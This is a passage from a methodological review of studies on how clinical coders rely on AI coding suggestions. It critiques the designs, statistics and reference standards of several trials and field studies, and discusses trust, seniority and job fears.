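The trial's website assigned people by alternation, switching between 0 and 1 so that every second person joined the same group, though Chomutare and colleagues call this randomisation. The usual risk with alternation is that a recruiter who knows which group comes next can steer people into it. That is unlikely here because the website assigned anonymous visitors automatically.

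The groups still differed in nationality. Six of the nine people in group 1 were Norwegian, compared with one of the six in group 2. All the notes were in Swedish, which most Scandinavian health staff can read, but Norwegians probably read Swedish medical notes more slowly than Swedes do. On the long notes, the trial therefore compared a mostly Swedish group with the tool to a mostly Norwegian group without it. Chance can easily produce such a split in groups this small, and assigning people separately within each country would have prevented it.

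The four median times in the table fit two explanations. The researchers' explanation is that the groups were equally fast, and that the tool saved a great deal of time on long notes and none on short ones. The other is that the tool cuts coding time by about 27% on all notes, and that the second group is about 38% faster than the first, with or without the tool. The trial can't show which is right because nobody coded notes of the same length both with and without the tool. The tool probably did save time, but the evidence that it helps only with long notes is much weaker.

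The statistical analysis adds to the uncertainty because it treated the 150 long-note timings as independent. They came from 15 people who each contributed ten, and a slow reader is slow on all ten notes. If, say, 30% of the variation in times came from differences between people, the 150 timings would carry about as much information as 41 independent ones, and the confidence interval for the time saved would run from roughly 40 to 200 seconds. The time saving would still be statistically significant, but the accuracy differences, which were already not significant, would become even less certain.

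In the trial's protocol, Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues (2024) planned to compare each participant's results from the two halves of the trial, but they later dropped this comparison because the long and short notes differed in difficulty. That is a weak reason, since a standard crossover analysis allows for a difference between periods, and each kind of note appeared both with and without the tool. The protocol's target was up to 30 participants. The team invited more than 100 coders, but only 17 enrolled, and two of them left incomplete data.

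The reference standard also changed between the protocol and the trial report. The protocol describes two coders who reviewed the notes independently and then resolved their disagreements. In the trial report, one senior Swedish coder recoded the 20 notes and could discuss difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague. With only ten notes of each length, one debatable reference code can change a group's accuracy by up to 10 points, as much as the largest difference the trial found.

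### The suggestions that nobody counted

Easy-ICD's website logged every suggestion and whether the participant accepted, changed or ignored it. The protocol included plans to examine how often coders adopted wrong suggestions and how those suggestions affected coders' performance. The published trial does not report either result, or how often the right code was among the suggestions.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chomutare and colleagues give a precision of 1.00 for short notes coded with the tool, although 27 of those 90 notes were coded wrongly. This figure could mislead a reader looking for signs of over-reliance, because it seems to mean that nobody entered a wrong code. The calculation probably averaged precision only over codes that were the right answer to some note, so a wrong code lowered precision only if it was the right code for another note.

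The trial's results weakly suggest under-reliance. In technical tests, the tool's top five predictions reached an F1 score of 0.88. F1 does not measure how often the right code is on the list, but suppose it was there for about 88% of notes in the trial. Coders with the tool were right on 69% of notes overall, so on about one note in five they would have passed over a suggestion that matched the reference standard. They may have rejected good advice or reasonably disagreed with the one reference coder.

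Calculating reliance would require the tool's list of suggestions, the person's codes and the reference codes for each of the 150 notes coded with the tool. Chomutare and colleagues published the raw data as a small spreadsheet but did not list its columns in the paper, so the public data may not be enough. If the suggestions are missing, someone with access to the tool and the 20 notes could fairly easily recover the 20 lists by running the tool again, assuming that it gives the same suggestions each time. The researchers froze the tool before the trial and offer the notes to qualified researchers on request.

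The analyst should then examine the results note by note. A list of five codes may contain four wrong ones by design, so someone who rejects four suggestions has not necessarily been careful. When the list included the right code, the analyst would count how many people chose it. When it didn't, the analyst would count how many people found the right code anyway, and compare this with how often people coding the same note without the tool found it. If 88% of lists included the right code, only two or three of the 20 notes would have a list without it, so the estimate of over-reliance would be very rough.

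The volunteers may also have been unusually favorable to AI. Chomutare and colleagues heard that some coders feared AI would take their jobs and that some staff saw the study as a test of their own performance. These people probably did not volunteer, and they may be the most likely to reject a tool's suggestions.

### An earlier test in Taiwan

In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked eight coders at a Taiwanese hospital to code ten cases each without the team's coding tool and then five different cases with it. A ninth coder, the most experienced, supplied the reference standard. The median F1 score rose from 0.832 to 0.922, but the median time hardly changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds.

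The tool is now of mainly historical interest, but the paper is unusual in giving each coder's results:

| Coder | F1 without tool | F1 with tool | Change in F1 | Time without tool | Time with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.801 | 0.893 | +0.092 | 7:49 | 5:11 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.960 | +0.060 | 8:19 | 6:01 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.951 | −0.029 | 4:57 | 6:16 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.950 | +0.083 | 5:02 | 7:32 |
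| 5 | 0.766 | 0.978 | +0.212 | 6:23 | 5:18 |
| 6 | 0.652 | 0.892 | +0.240 | 5:23 | 3:53 |
| 7 | 0.815 | 0.838 | +0.023 | 5:45 | 5:25 |
| 8 | 0.848 | 0.827 | −0.021 | 5:33 | 6:43 |

Six coders improved and two got worse. One of the two was coder 3, who had been the best of the eight. Both also took more than a minute longer per case. Wrong suggestions may have misled them, or they may have spent the extra time checking suggestions and scored lower because their cases were harder. A fall of 0.02 or 0.03 over five cases may be due to one or two codes.

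The gains are just as hard to interpret. The two coders with the lowest scores improved the most, which may be because the tool helps weak coders or because they were unlucky with their first ten cases, since unusually low scores tend to rise on a second attempt. Everyone worked without the tool first, so practice could also have helped, and the second set of cases may have been easier.

Chen and colleagues report the improvement as significant (*P* < 0.05), but an exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the eight pairs of scores gives a *P* value of about 0.055. With so few people, one coder's score can determine whether the result is significant. A better design would have had half the coders start with the tool and would have swapped the two sets of cases between the halves.

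The tool scored an F1 of 0.715 for diagnosis codes on its developers' test data. If it did no better on these cases, coders who reached 0.922 with it must have rejected many of its wrong suggestions or added codes it had missed. Chen and colleagues did not count these rejections or additions, so the data cannot show whether coder 3 relied on the tool too much or coder 8 too little.

### CliniCoCo and the errors already in the record

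Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, describe CliniCoCo, a system trained on records from two Chinese hospitals. Coders' knowledge enters it at three points:

- **Preparing the data.** The system first assigns rough codes from the disease names that doctors wrote. It then picks records for coders to label by hand, favouring codes that still have few examples.
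- **Making predictions.** For each new record, the system finds the three most similar records that coders have labelled and gives their codes a 30% weight in its prediction.
- **Choosing codes.** The coder can move a slider to see more or fewer suggestions, view highlighted evidence, and open the similar records.

Nine coders from a third hospital tested it on ten records. Three were senior, three were junior and three were interns. Each used only one method: the full system, a simple version that showed only its predictions, or coding by hand. That apparently left one person for each combination of experience level and method. The paper's summary reports that senior coders' F1 score can rise from 0.72 to more than 0.93, but this seems to compare one senior coder with another.

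The headline time saving is 40%, but in the detailed results it is 30–40% for the two AI versions, which took 10 to 12 minutes per record. The full system was slightly slower than the simple one. Gao and colleagues suggest that using the slider and other features took the extra time.

The paper also reports that coders with the full system corrected three times as many missing codes as coders working by hand. The errors were in the doctor's list of diagnoses rather than in the AI's suggestions, so this result doesn't show whether coders over-relied on the AI. In Chinese hospitals, the doctor fills in this list, and the coder works from it and the rest of the record. Gao and colleagues had altered such lists by making some diagnoses vaguer, replacing some with wrong ones and deleting others. They measured whether the AI helped coders correct the lists, but not what coders did when the AI was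 wrong.

The number of deleted diagnoses was probably small as well. Records in the dataset had about five codes each. If the ten test records had the 30% error rate used elsewhere in the study, with errors split equally among the three types, about five diagnoses were missing.

The intern's result is more informative about reliance. The intern with the full system did far better than the one working by hand but worse than the system alone, so that intern must have rejected correct codes, added wrong ones or set the slider badly. Gao and colleagues attribute this to limited coding knowledge. The senior and junior coders did better than the system alone, so their changes helped overall.

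In interviews, coders said they preferred to lower the threshold and see more suggestions. Gao and colleagues think this may reflect a lack of trust in the system as well as a wish to search less. This preference also makes reliance harder to measure, because a coder who asks for more suggestions will see more wrong ones. To compare coders' acceptance rates, researchers would need to log where each coder set the threshold slider.

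### How averages hide over-reliance

A tool can make coders faster and more accurate on average while causing them to miss codes they would have found alone. The invented example of coder A shows how. The first column below uses the figures given earlier for work without the tool:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct codes entered, of the 400 the tool suggests | 300 | 380 |
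| Correct codes entered, of the 100 the tool misses | 75 | 40 |
| Wrong codes entered | 10 | 24 |
| F1 score | 0.847 | 0.890 |

With the tool, the coder assigns more than twice as many wrong codes and overlooks 35 more of the codes that the tool missed. Her F1 score still rises because the tool helps her find 80 others. Someone who saw only the F1 score would consider the tool a success, and for many purposes they would be right. But if the 35 lost codes are for rare diseases or serious complications, the hospital may be worse off with the tool and not know it.

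Time saved is ambiguous in another way. A coder may finish sooner because the tool spared her a search through thousands of codes, or because she stopped reading once the list looked complete. Over-reliance should make a tool look faster, since coders spend less time checking.

A small but steady number of harmful cases can also go unnoticed in an average. *Stuck on Suggestions* counted such cases in pathology and found automation bias, strictly defined, about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. The Easy-ICD trial could not have detected a problem of that size, because its interval for accuracy on long notes was about 30 percentage points wide.

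Nassar and colleagues warn that the strong performance of ProFees, their tool for visit codes, may create automation bias, and they recommend continued training for users. *Code Like Humans* (2025), which presents another coding system, leaves the possible sources of automation bias to future research.

### Other trials from 2025 and 2026

The test in *MKE-Coder* avoids one weakness of the earlier Taiwanese test because the same four people coded the same records with each tool and without one. With the evidence tool, the novices worked 34% faster than without a tool, and the two more experienced coders worked 37% faster.

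With the other tool in that test, the experienced pair's accuracy was only 0.05 percentage points higher than when they worked alone, by subtraction from the published figures. This average cannot explain why the gain was so small. The pair may have ignored the tool's suggestions, or they may have gained from the right ones and lost about as much from the wrong ones. A hospital would encourage coders to use the tool more in the first case and to check its suggestions more carefully in the second.

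In 2026, Dai and colleagues reported a larger test in working conditions, a 13-week randomised trial with ten certified coding specialists. AI assistance reduced coding time while overall accuracy held steady, though gains in accuracy on some codes could again have cancelled out losses on others.

A 2026 trial of a related task shows how to analyse results when each person reads many notes. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, 17 research staff searched clinical notes for harmful immune reactions to treatment, with and without AI help. The median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds with AI help. After accounting for repeated readings by the same person, the analysis still found an average saving of 2.7 minutes (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.9). AI help also improved accuracy and made the staff agree with one another more often,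 as shared suggestions often do.

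## Field studies in working coding departments

A field study follows coders through their ordinary work, where they have quotas to meet and their codes are used for billing. It can run for months and cover far more records than a laboratory experiment, but researchers have less control over who uses the tool and when. Two such studies, one at a hospital in Taiwan and one at an American company, are large enough to examine closely. Both measured performance mainly by how long coders took, which is weak evidence of whether they accepted wrong codes or rejected correct ones.

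### The Kaohsiung trial

The Taiwanese study is the 13-week trial that Dai and colleagues ran at Kaohsiung Medical University Chung-Ho Memorial Hospital from October to December 2024. Eleven certified coding specialists enrolled, and the analysis covers ten of them, who had 12 years' experience on average. A randomised schedule rotated each coder, week by week, between coding by hand and three AI tools:

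- HAN, an older kind of neural network that highlights the key terms behind its codes
- PubMedGPT-2, a small language model trained on abstracts of medical papers
- BioMistral, a medical language model about nine times larger

Coders knew whether they had AI help, but the researchers did not tell them which tool they had. The highlighting probably gave HAN away.

The software timed each case from when the coder opened the coding screen until they clicked save. Dai and colleagues collected 12,455 discharge summaries, kept 10,688 after quality checks, and dropped the fastest and slowest 2.5% of times. Coders were faster with every tool than by hand (*P* < 0.001 for each). PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and then HAN, but the paper gives the number of seconds only in a chart. The average of 22 minutes per record quoted in the first section cannot serve as the baseline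 because it comes from another hospital (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Model selection meets clinical semantics*).

The very small *P* values overstate the evidence. As in the Easy-ICD trial, the analysis treated every record as independent. But the schedule assigned whole weeks, so the trial had at most 130 coder-weeks to compare (ten coders for 13 weeks), each with about 82 records. If 5% of the variation in times came from differences between coder-weeks, the 10,688 records would provide about as much information as 2,100 independent ones. A large time saving would easily remain statistically significant after this correction, but a small one might not.

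### Was accuracy maintained?

The paper's abstract states that AI assistance reduced coding time "while maintaining accuracy", but the main text does not show that accuracy was maintained. It compares coding time across the four ways of working and satisfaction across the three tools. Its accuracy figures are for the models. Dai and colleagues ran each model on the trial's records and compared the output with the codes the coders had saved. The best version of BioMistral reached an F1 score of 0.779.

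That reference standard is contaminated, because the coders had assigned many of the codes with AI suggestions on the screen.

The published scores allow a rough check of how much this mattered. The basic version of BioMistral scored 0.780 on older test records and 0.754 on the trial's records, a fall of 0.026. Mistral and Llama2, two models that the coders never saw, fell by 0.024 and 0.026. If coders had copied many of BioMistral's mistakes, its score should have fallen less than theirs. But coders saw BioMistral's output for only some of the records, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so some copying could have gone unnoticed.

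Researchers could use the hospital's data for a much better test. They could run BioMistral on every record, then compare how often the saved codes matched its output in weeks when coders saw its suggestions and in weeks when they worked by hand. The difference would show how far the suggestions changed the coding. An expert who did not know which tool the coder had used could then recode a sample from each group to see whether the changes were improvements.

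Coders in the study entered some codes that were missing from the models' training records, such as Z86.16 for a personal history of COVID-19. The models could not produce these codes, so the coders must have found them on their own. Dai and colleagues do not report how often this happened or whether the coders had AI help at the time.

Comparing the three tools raises further doubts:

| Tool | F1 on the trial's records | Time saved | Satisfaction |
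|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral (basic version) | 0.754 | Second | Highest |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.528 | Most | Second |
| HAN | 0.222 | Least | Lowest |

HAN produced only about one in six of the codes that coders saved, and two-thirds of its codes did not match theirs. If the version they used was this weak, it is odd that they worked faster with it. Its highlights may have helped them find the right passage, or coders may have entered fewer codes when using it. Work may also have been going faster for other reasons in the weeks when they used HAN.

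PubMedGPT-2 saved more time than BioMistral, although it missed 58% of the codes that coders saved, compared with 27% for BioMistral. Coders may have worked faster because they treated PubMedGPT-2's shorter lists as complete. Comparing the average number of codes saved per record with each tool would help to test this, since over-reliance of this kind should leave records with fewer codes.

The tools may also have been getting worse. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases*, tested an earlier GPT-2 model at the same hospital. It scored 0.667 on older records and 0.621 on records from early 2023. PubMedGPT-2's score of 0.528 in late 2024 was lower still, although the three tests used different reference codes. A coder who learned to trust a tool when it was new may not notice a gradual decline.

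### Why use of the AI rose

Dai and colleagues report that uptake, the share of all summaries that the enrolled coders handled with AI assistance, rose from 37% in October to 80% in November and 91% in December. They take this as a sign that coders can quickly become familiar with AI and come to trust it if they have good training and support from managers.

The monthly share of AI-assisted records is hard to reconcile with a randomised schedule. If one of the four ways of working was manual and coders spent equal time on each, AI should have assisted about 75% of records each month. The actual share was half that in October and well above it in December.

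There are several possible reasons, and only the first has much to do with trust. Coders may have worked by hand in some of their AI weeks at first. The schedule may also have put more manual weeks early on. A nationwide change to a new version of ICD-10-CM cut the rotation short, which may have removed some manual weeks from the end. Dai and colleagues add that the hospital bills long stays monthly, so one patient can count several times and push the figure up or down.

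The rise also makes the time result less reliable. If coders handled the same number of records each month, about two-thirds of the manual records came from October, compared with less than a fifth of the AI-assisted ones. Anything that made coding faster in December than in October would therefore look like an effect of AI. Suppose AI made no difference, but every record took 10 minutes in October, 9 in November and 8 in December. The manual average would be 9.6 minutes and the AI average 8.7, a false saving of about 50 seconds per record.

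Dai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their main analysis did not adjust for the week, and they advise against attributing the time savings entirely to the tools. For future trials, they suggest adjusting for time and using other designs, such as a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start using the tool on different dates. They also note that coders had used the same screen without AI since February 2023, so learning a new layout should not have affected the results much. But according to the 2024 paper, an AI-assisted system was already part of the coders' workflow by then, so some of them may have seen AI suggestions long before the trial.

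Even an accurate uptake figure would not measure reliance. A coder who opens the AI screen and ignores every suggestion counts the same as one who accepts them all. Coders A and B from the earlier example would both have an uptake of 100%, although B accepted far more of the wrong suggestions. Low uptake is somewhat more informative, because coders cannot use good suggestions they never see, but a manager would still need to know whether the tool was good enough to be worth using.

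### The coder who refused

The eleventh coder, who was close to retirement, withdrew early because they did not want to use the AI screen. They also refused to complete the satisfaction survey. Dai and colleagues excluded this coder from all analyses.

Excluding the eleventh coder removed what may have been the trial's clearest case of under-reliance. If this coder had stayed, handled as many records as the others and never used AI, uptake in December would have been 82% instead of 91%, and satisfaction would probably have been lower. The effect on coding time cannot be estimated because the paper does not report how fast this coder worked.

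Trials usually keep coders who refuse to use the tool in the analysis, in their assigned group, because a hospital that buys the tool must account for staff who will not use it. The published results apply only to coders willing to work with AI. One refusal among eleven people is too few to estimate how common refusal is, but it shows that a dataset can omit the people who distrust AI most.

### Satisfaction by tool and by coder

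During the trial, the software prompted coders at random moments to rate their satisfaction on a five-point scale. Dai and colleagues analysed 1,947 answers. BioMistral received the largest share of positive ratings, followed by PubMedGPT-2 and HAN.

The simpler of two possible explanations for HAN's low rating is that coders disliked its codes, which matched their own far less often than the other tools' did. The other is that they disliked highlights, since HAN was the tool that highlighted key terms. Only a test of the same model with and without highlights could separate the two. Coders also preferred BioMistral to PubMedGPT-2 although PubMedGPT-2 saved them more time, so a tool that saves more time does not always satisfy coders more.

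Dai and colleagues found that coders with under ten years' experience gave lower satisfaction ratings, and those with 10 to 24 years gave higher ones. They had expected the reverse, because they thought less experienced coders would accept new technology more readily. Ratings were also higher among coders with advanced certification or a background in healthcare administration, and lower among those with a medical background. Generation Y was less satisfied than both Generation X and Generation Z. Dai and colleagues suggest that experienced coders can use AI to check their own work, while junior coders may be unsure how to judge its suggestions.

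This account is plausible, but ten coders are too few to support it. The 1,947 answers average nearly 200 per coder, so one person who dislikes the software can supply 200 low ratings. If three of the ten coders had under ten years' experience, and experience made no difference, all three would still be among the five least satisfied one time in 12. The researchers also examined education, certification and generation, and each extra comparison makes a chance pattern more likely. These traits also overlap, because coders with few years in the job are usually young. Dai and colleagues themselves call the results exploratory.

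Hospitals also publish satisfaction figures outside trials. The National Taiwan University Hospital (NTUH) reports that 95% of users are satisfied with its coding AI, that the tool saves 14% of labour hours, and that coding consistency has reached 97.3%. The satisfaction and consistency figures do not measure whether the codes are correct.

### A study of 1.2 million charts

Weiguang Wang, Guodong Gao and Ritu Agarwal carried out the American study at a publicly traded company that codes medical charts for insurers. Inovalon, a company, funded the study, and the final version, *Friend or Foe?*, appeared in *Management Science* in 2023. The figures below come from an earlier version in Wang's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Healthcare Quality and Efficiency*.

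The coders did risk adjustment coding, which means searching a patient's whole chart for conditions, such as diabetes, that raise the payment for that patient's care. The code for each such condition is worth several thousand dollars on average. The AI highlighted sentences that might support one of these codes and suggested which one, and the coder made the decision. The AI found roughly 95% of the relevant sentences, but only about 30% of its highlights were right, so coders had to dismiss about seven in every ten.

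The company switched the tool on in July 2018 for 80 coders, while 468 others continued without it. Wang compared the two groups before and after the change, using 1,231,447 charts. The company assigned charts to coders at random, so neither group could pick the easy ones. The 80 coders were not a random sample, because managers helped to select people with a wide range of seniority and favoured those likely to stay, as turnover was high.

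The estimated time saving depends heavily on the adjustments made. Simple averages over all charts show that the AI group became about 0.4 minutes faster per chart relative to the other group. Wang's main analysis, which compares each coder with their own earlier work and adjusts for factors such as chart length, gives a saving of 1.6 minutes, or 11% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 2.7 minutes). This is the better estimate because it allows for coders joining and leaving.

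In a simpler comparison of the two groups, the saving also grew from 0.4 minutes in August to 1.6 in October. Coders may have been learning how to use the highlights, or the difference between the groups may have grown for other reasons.

The AI tool saved coders the most time in the morning (2.9 minutes per chart), when they were also fastest without it, and less in the afternoon (1.7 minutes). At night, when they were slowest, it saved only 0.4 minutes, which was not statistically significant. If tired coders had trusted the highlights and stopped reading, the tool should have saved them a lot of time at night, so the result is weak evidence against that kind of over-reliance. However, tired coders might have read slowly and still missed what the tool missed.

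Wang assumes that quality stayed constant, because the company reviewed random charts and retrained anyone whose reported codes were less than 90% accurate. That rule may not catch missing codes, since it applies only to the codes that coders reported. In the worst case, coders would read only what the tool highlighted and miss about 5% of codes, or one code in every 70 charts. That would be about 800 codes over the 58,058 charts that the AI group coded after the launch.

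The average number of codes per chart changed too much for a 5% loss of this kind to be visible. It fell from 0.42 to 0.27 in the AI group and from 0.58 to 0.33 in the other group, and the mix of work also changed considerably over the same period.

### Task experience, seniority and trust

Wang classed coders with at least ten years in the job as senior. In the AI group, the 53 junior coders saved 2.1 minutes per chart, while the 27 senior coders took 0.1 minutes longer. The difference between junior and senior coders was statistically significant, and it held when Wang moved the cutoff to 8, 9, 11 or 12 years. But the estimate for senior coders is imprecise and is compatible with effects from a saving of 1.3 minutes to a loss of 1.6.

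*Friend or Foe?* distinguishes task experience, which is how much of this specific work a person has done, from seniority, which is the broader experience that comes with years of employment. The two often go together, but a coder with five busy years may have coded more charts of this kind than one with 15 years. People with more task experience gained more from the AI, while senior people gained less than junior ones. A manager who looked only at years of service would miss the effect of task experience.

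*Friend or Foe?* attributes the smaller gain to senior workers' lower trust in the AI, not to seniority itself, and says this lower trust probably comes from their broader responsibilities. In the thesis, Wang followed the statistical analysis with qualitative research, in which senior coders expressed strong resistance to the AI and little trust in it. *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, adds that senior workers were more sensitive to the tool's imperfections. In it, Agarwal explains that senior employees care about the organisation and see the risks of relying on AI.

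The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the difference in time. Nobody assigned coders to high or low trust, so the causation could run the other way. A senior coder who already knew where to look in a chart would gain little from the highlights, and might trust the tool less as a result.

Low trust also does not prove under-reliance, because a coder has good reason to be sceptical when seven highlights in ten are wrong. Senior coders who kept reading the whole chart would save no time, but they could find the 5% of codes that the tool missed. Junior coders who read only the highlights would be faster but would miss those codes. In the study's results, the more careful group would then appear to be the one that failed to benefit. To tell whether the senior coders were too distrustful, a researcher would have to check the suggestions they rejected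 and the codes they added.

### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies seem to conflict. Coders with under ten years' experience were less satisfied with AI in Kaohsiung, but in the American company they gained the most from it, and their senior colleagues trusted it least.

Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from comparing satisfaction with productivity. A junior coder can work faster with a tool while worrying that it is causing them to make mistakes. The Kaohsiung paper does not report time savings by experience, so the two studies did not measure the same thing.

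The tools also differed in what their users had to do. The Kaohsiung tools proposed diagnosis codes of every kind, and the hospital records they were built on contained nearly 12,000 different codes. A junior coder may struggle to judge an unfamiliar code. The American tool covered a much smaller set of conditions and mainly pointed to sentences, which helps people who do not yet know where to look. Users' responsibilities may also have differed. *Friend or Foe?* links distrust to the wider duties of senior staff, but the Kaohsiung paper does not describe how its coders' duties varied with experience.

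The missing eleventh coder was near retirement and rejected the AI outright, which is consistent with the American study's findings. If that coder's ratings had been included, the most experienced group in Kaohsiung might have looked much less satisfied.

The American finding deserves more weight because it comes from 80 users and a large comparison group, and time is a more objective measure than a satisfaction rating. But it covers only one company, one task and a tool from 2018. The Kaohsiung study adds almost nothing about seniority beyond a warning that junior coders may also have difficulties.

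### Experienced workers who reject good advice

A study of IT support has the measurement that both coding studies lack, because its researchers knew which advice was correct. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury analysed an experiment at a large Indian technology company, where 154 support staff volunteered to test a new tool. Each was assigned four technical problems to solve both by hand and with the tool, in random order. The tool listed likely solutions from a library of about 7,000, much as a coding tool lists likely codes. Its top recommendation was right about 90% of the time, and the organisers made sure the right solution was always on the list.

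On average, people solved the same share of problems with the tool as without it. Staff with moderate experience did better with it, those with the least experience did worse, and those with the most did about the same. Both the least and the most experienced often set a problem aside without choosing a solution, even though the right one was on the screen.

The least and most experienced staff seem to have given up on problems for different reasons. Inexperienced staff tended to give up on harder problems, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to solve than the problems the inexperienced staff attempted. The most experienced staff gave up on problems that were no harder than the rest, but when they attempted a problem with the tool, they were the most likely to solve it. Allen and Choudhury conclude that experience makes people better at judging advice but also more reluctant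 to take it.

In interviews, the most experienced staff said they felt responsible for the consequences, since running the wrong solution could bring down an important server. One remarked that an inexperienced employee "will never think like that." They also distrusted a recommendation that was only a short label, with no way to see what it would do to connected systems.

These two opposing effects could explain the American coding results. Task experience may help coders judge suggestions, while seniority brings responsibilities that make them less willing to accept those suggestions. The IT study could not separate the two effects because it measured experience only in years. Each person also took part in only one four-hour session, and Allen and Choudhury describe their analysis of the reasons as exploratory.

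The comparison with coding is limited because an IT worker who accepts a bad recommendation may cause immediate damage, whereas a coder can check a suggestion against the record before saving it. That should make coders less afraid of the tool. But a senior coder who answers for a department's audits has good reason to feel accountable for codes that bring in thousands of dollars. Feeling accountable may lead them to check suggestions more carefully, which protects the record, or to dismiss suggestions unread, which means rejecting correct codes along with wrong ones.

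## Observation, interviews and usage logs

Speed and satisfaction figures don't show why a coder accepted one suggestion and dismissed another. Some researchers have looked for reasons by watching people at work, interviewing them or reading the software's logs. These methods can track habits over months, but they rarely include a reference standard, so they seldom show whether an accepted code was right.

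### Specialists who expect the tool to be wrong

Bossen and Pine (2023), in *Batman and Robin in Healthcare Knowledge Work*, studied how clinical documentation integrity specialists in the United States work with a computer-assisted coding system, which scans patients' charts and suggests codes. The specialists, who are usually nurses or coders, read the same charts in near real time and get doctors to make their notes more accurate, consistent and complete. For example, they might ask a doctor which type of heart failure a patient has.

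*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, summarises long-term fieldwork with clinical coding specialists. The specialists found that the suggested codes were often wrong, sometimes so wrong that they were funny, but they still valued the tool as a helper. They treated the suggestions as a "rough draft", which they checked and corrected repeatedly, and they took full responsibility for the result.

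Bossen and Pine credit six conditions for this:

- The tool fitted flexibly into the specialists' routine. Bossen and Pine compare this to "unremarkable AI", the idea that AI should blend into existing work without demanding attention.
- It helped them make sense of the chart.
- They knew that it was unreliable in predictable ways.
- They had seen its value for themselves.
- They stayed in control.
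- They could experiment with it, and this made them reflect and learn.

Most of these conditions depend on the job as much as on the software. A documentation specialist has to read the chart anyway to find gaps in the notes, and a wrong suggestion at that stage is not yet final. A coder finishing a bill against a daily target has less freedom to experiment, so the same tool might lead to worse decisions in the coding office.

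The specialists could also laugh only at the errors they noticed. They would not comment on a wrong code that seemed plausible to them, and an observer with no reference standard would have no reason to write it down. Interviews can miss these errors too. Levy and colleagues found that people who were missing more concepts believed the tool had made them more thorough. Watching someone accept a code also doesn't show whether she would have entered it without the suggestion.

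Much of the research on documentation work doesn't check whether the output is correct. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, only 11 covered administrative and documentation tasks. Nine of the 11 used interviews, observation or written comments, and four checked the quality of the output against a correct answer. Nine reported favourable results. In the full review, 57 studies measured trust. Of these, 41 asked people about their trust, 17 looked at behaviour, and six compared trust with whether the AI was right.

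Fieldwork reveals tasks that timings leave out. Strong and colleagues list checking the AI's output, dealing with false alarms, recording the reasons for a decision and explaining the system to coworkers. The timer in the Kaohsiung trial stopped when the coder saved the codes, so it would not have counted a conversation the next day about a suggestion that looked wrong.

### When errors are predictable

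Errors often damage trust. Strong and colleagues mention studies in which clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw a system fail, even though it was performing about as well as expected. The documentation specialists, by contrast, had learned what kinds of mistakes to expect, so they could use a poor tool sensibly.

Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions and 30 are wrong. It takes 35 of the 100 from lists of past conditions, such as the kidney stone in 2011, and 25 of the wrong codes are among those 35. A specialist who has learned this checks the 35 against the chart and accepts the other 65 at a glance. Assume that she catches every wrong code she checks:

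| | Wrong suggestions | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most errors are among past conditions | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Errors are spread evenly | 30 | 10 or 11 | 19 or 20 |
| An update removes most errors among past conditions | 10 | 1 | 9 |

A coder who checks about a third of the suggestions catches most of the errors when they cluster, but far fewer when they could be anywhere.

Relying on such a habit is dangerous when the tool changes, as the last row shows. The updated tool makes a third as many mistakes, but nine of the ten are in places she doesn't check, so she accepts nearly twice as many wrong codes as before. To change what she checks, she would need to hear about the update or discover its effects by experimenting. A specialist who relies on knowing a tool's weak points also needs to know which conditions it tends to miss, since checking its suggestions won't reveal those.

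The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly and may miss the few errors that occur. The specialists in Bossen and Pine's study probably kept checking because their tool made frequent, silly mistakes. The study predates current tools built on language models, which make fewer but more plausible mistakes. It therefore gives little assurance that people will stay as alert with these tools.

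### Fear for jobs

Most recent surveys of how coders and documentation specialists view AI come from trade bodies and companies. The Association of Clinical Documentation Integrity Specialists (ACDIS) surveyed its council of department leaders with Solventum, a software company that sells such tools. ACDIS's *AI’s Impact on CDI* (2024) gives neither the number of respondents nor a response rate, although the percentages in its tables fit a total of 302. The leaders reported these effects of documentation technology, among others:

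| Effect | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Higher productivity | 67% |
| More scrutiny from the organisation's leadership | 24% |
| A perception that the work needs less critical thinking | 19% |
| More time to educate doctors | 14% |
| Fear that the technology will replace jobs | 12% |
| Fewer staff needed | 6% |

The 12% is the share of leaders who reported this fear as an effect of the technology, not the share of specialists who were afraid. Staff may hide such worries from their managers. The question also covered all the department's software, including programs that only sort stays into payment groups.

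According to the ICD10monitor opinion piece *Recognizing Human Expertise in the Era of Technology*, job loss was a real concern when computer-assisted coding first arrived, but the impact since then has been "somewhat underwhelming". Autonomous products like the one AKASA announced in October 2026 give coders a better reason to worry than they had in 2024.

It is hard to predict how fear would affect reliance. A coder who feels threatened might reject good suggestions to show that the hospital still needs her, or accept bad ones to keep her speed up. The ACDIS survey did not link fear to decisions about individual codes. Of the leaders, 31% ranked staff resistance as the smallest of seven obstacles to new software, but leaders may not see quieter resistance, such as opening a list of suggestions and ignoring it.

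### Who answers for the code

Thirteen papers in Strong and colleagues' review hold that the clinician remains responsible for a decision made with AI. Two others note that suppliers and workflow designers increasingly influence such decisions.

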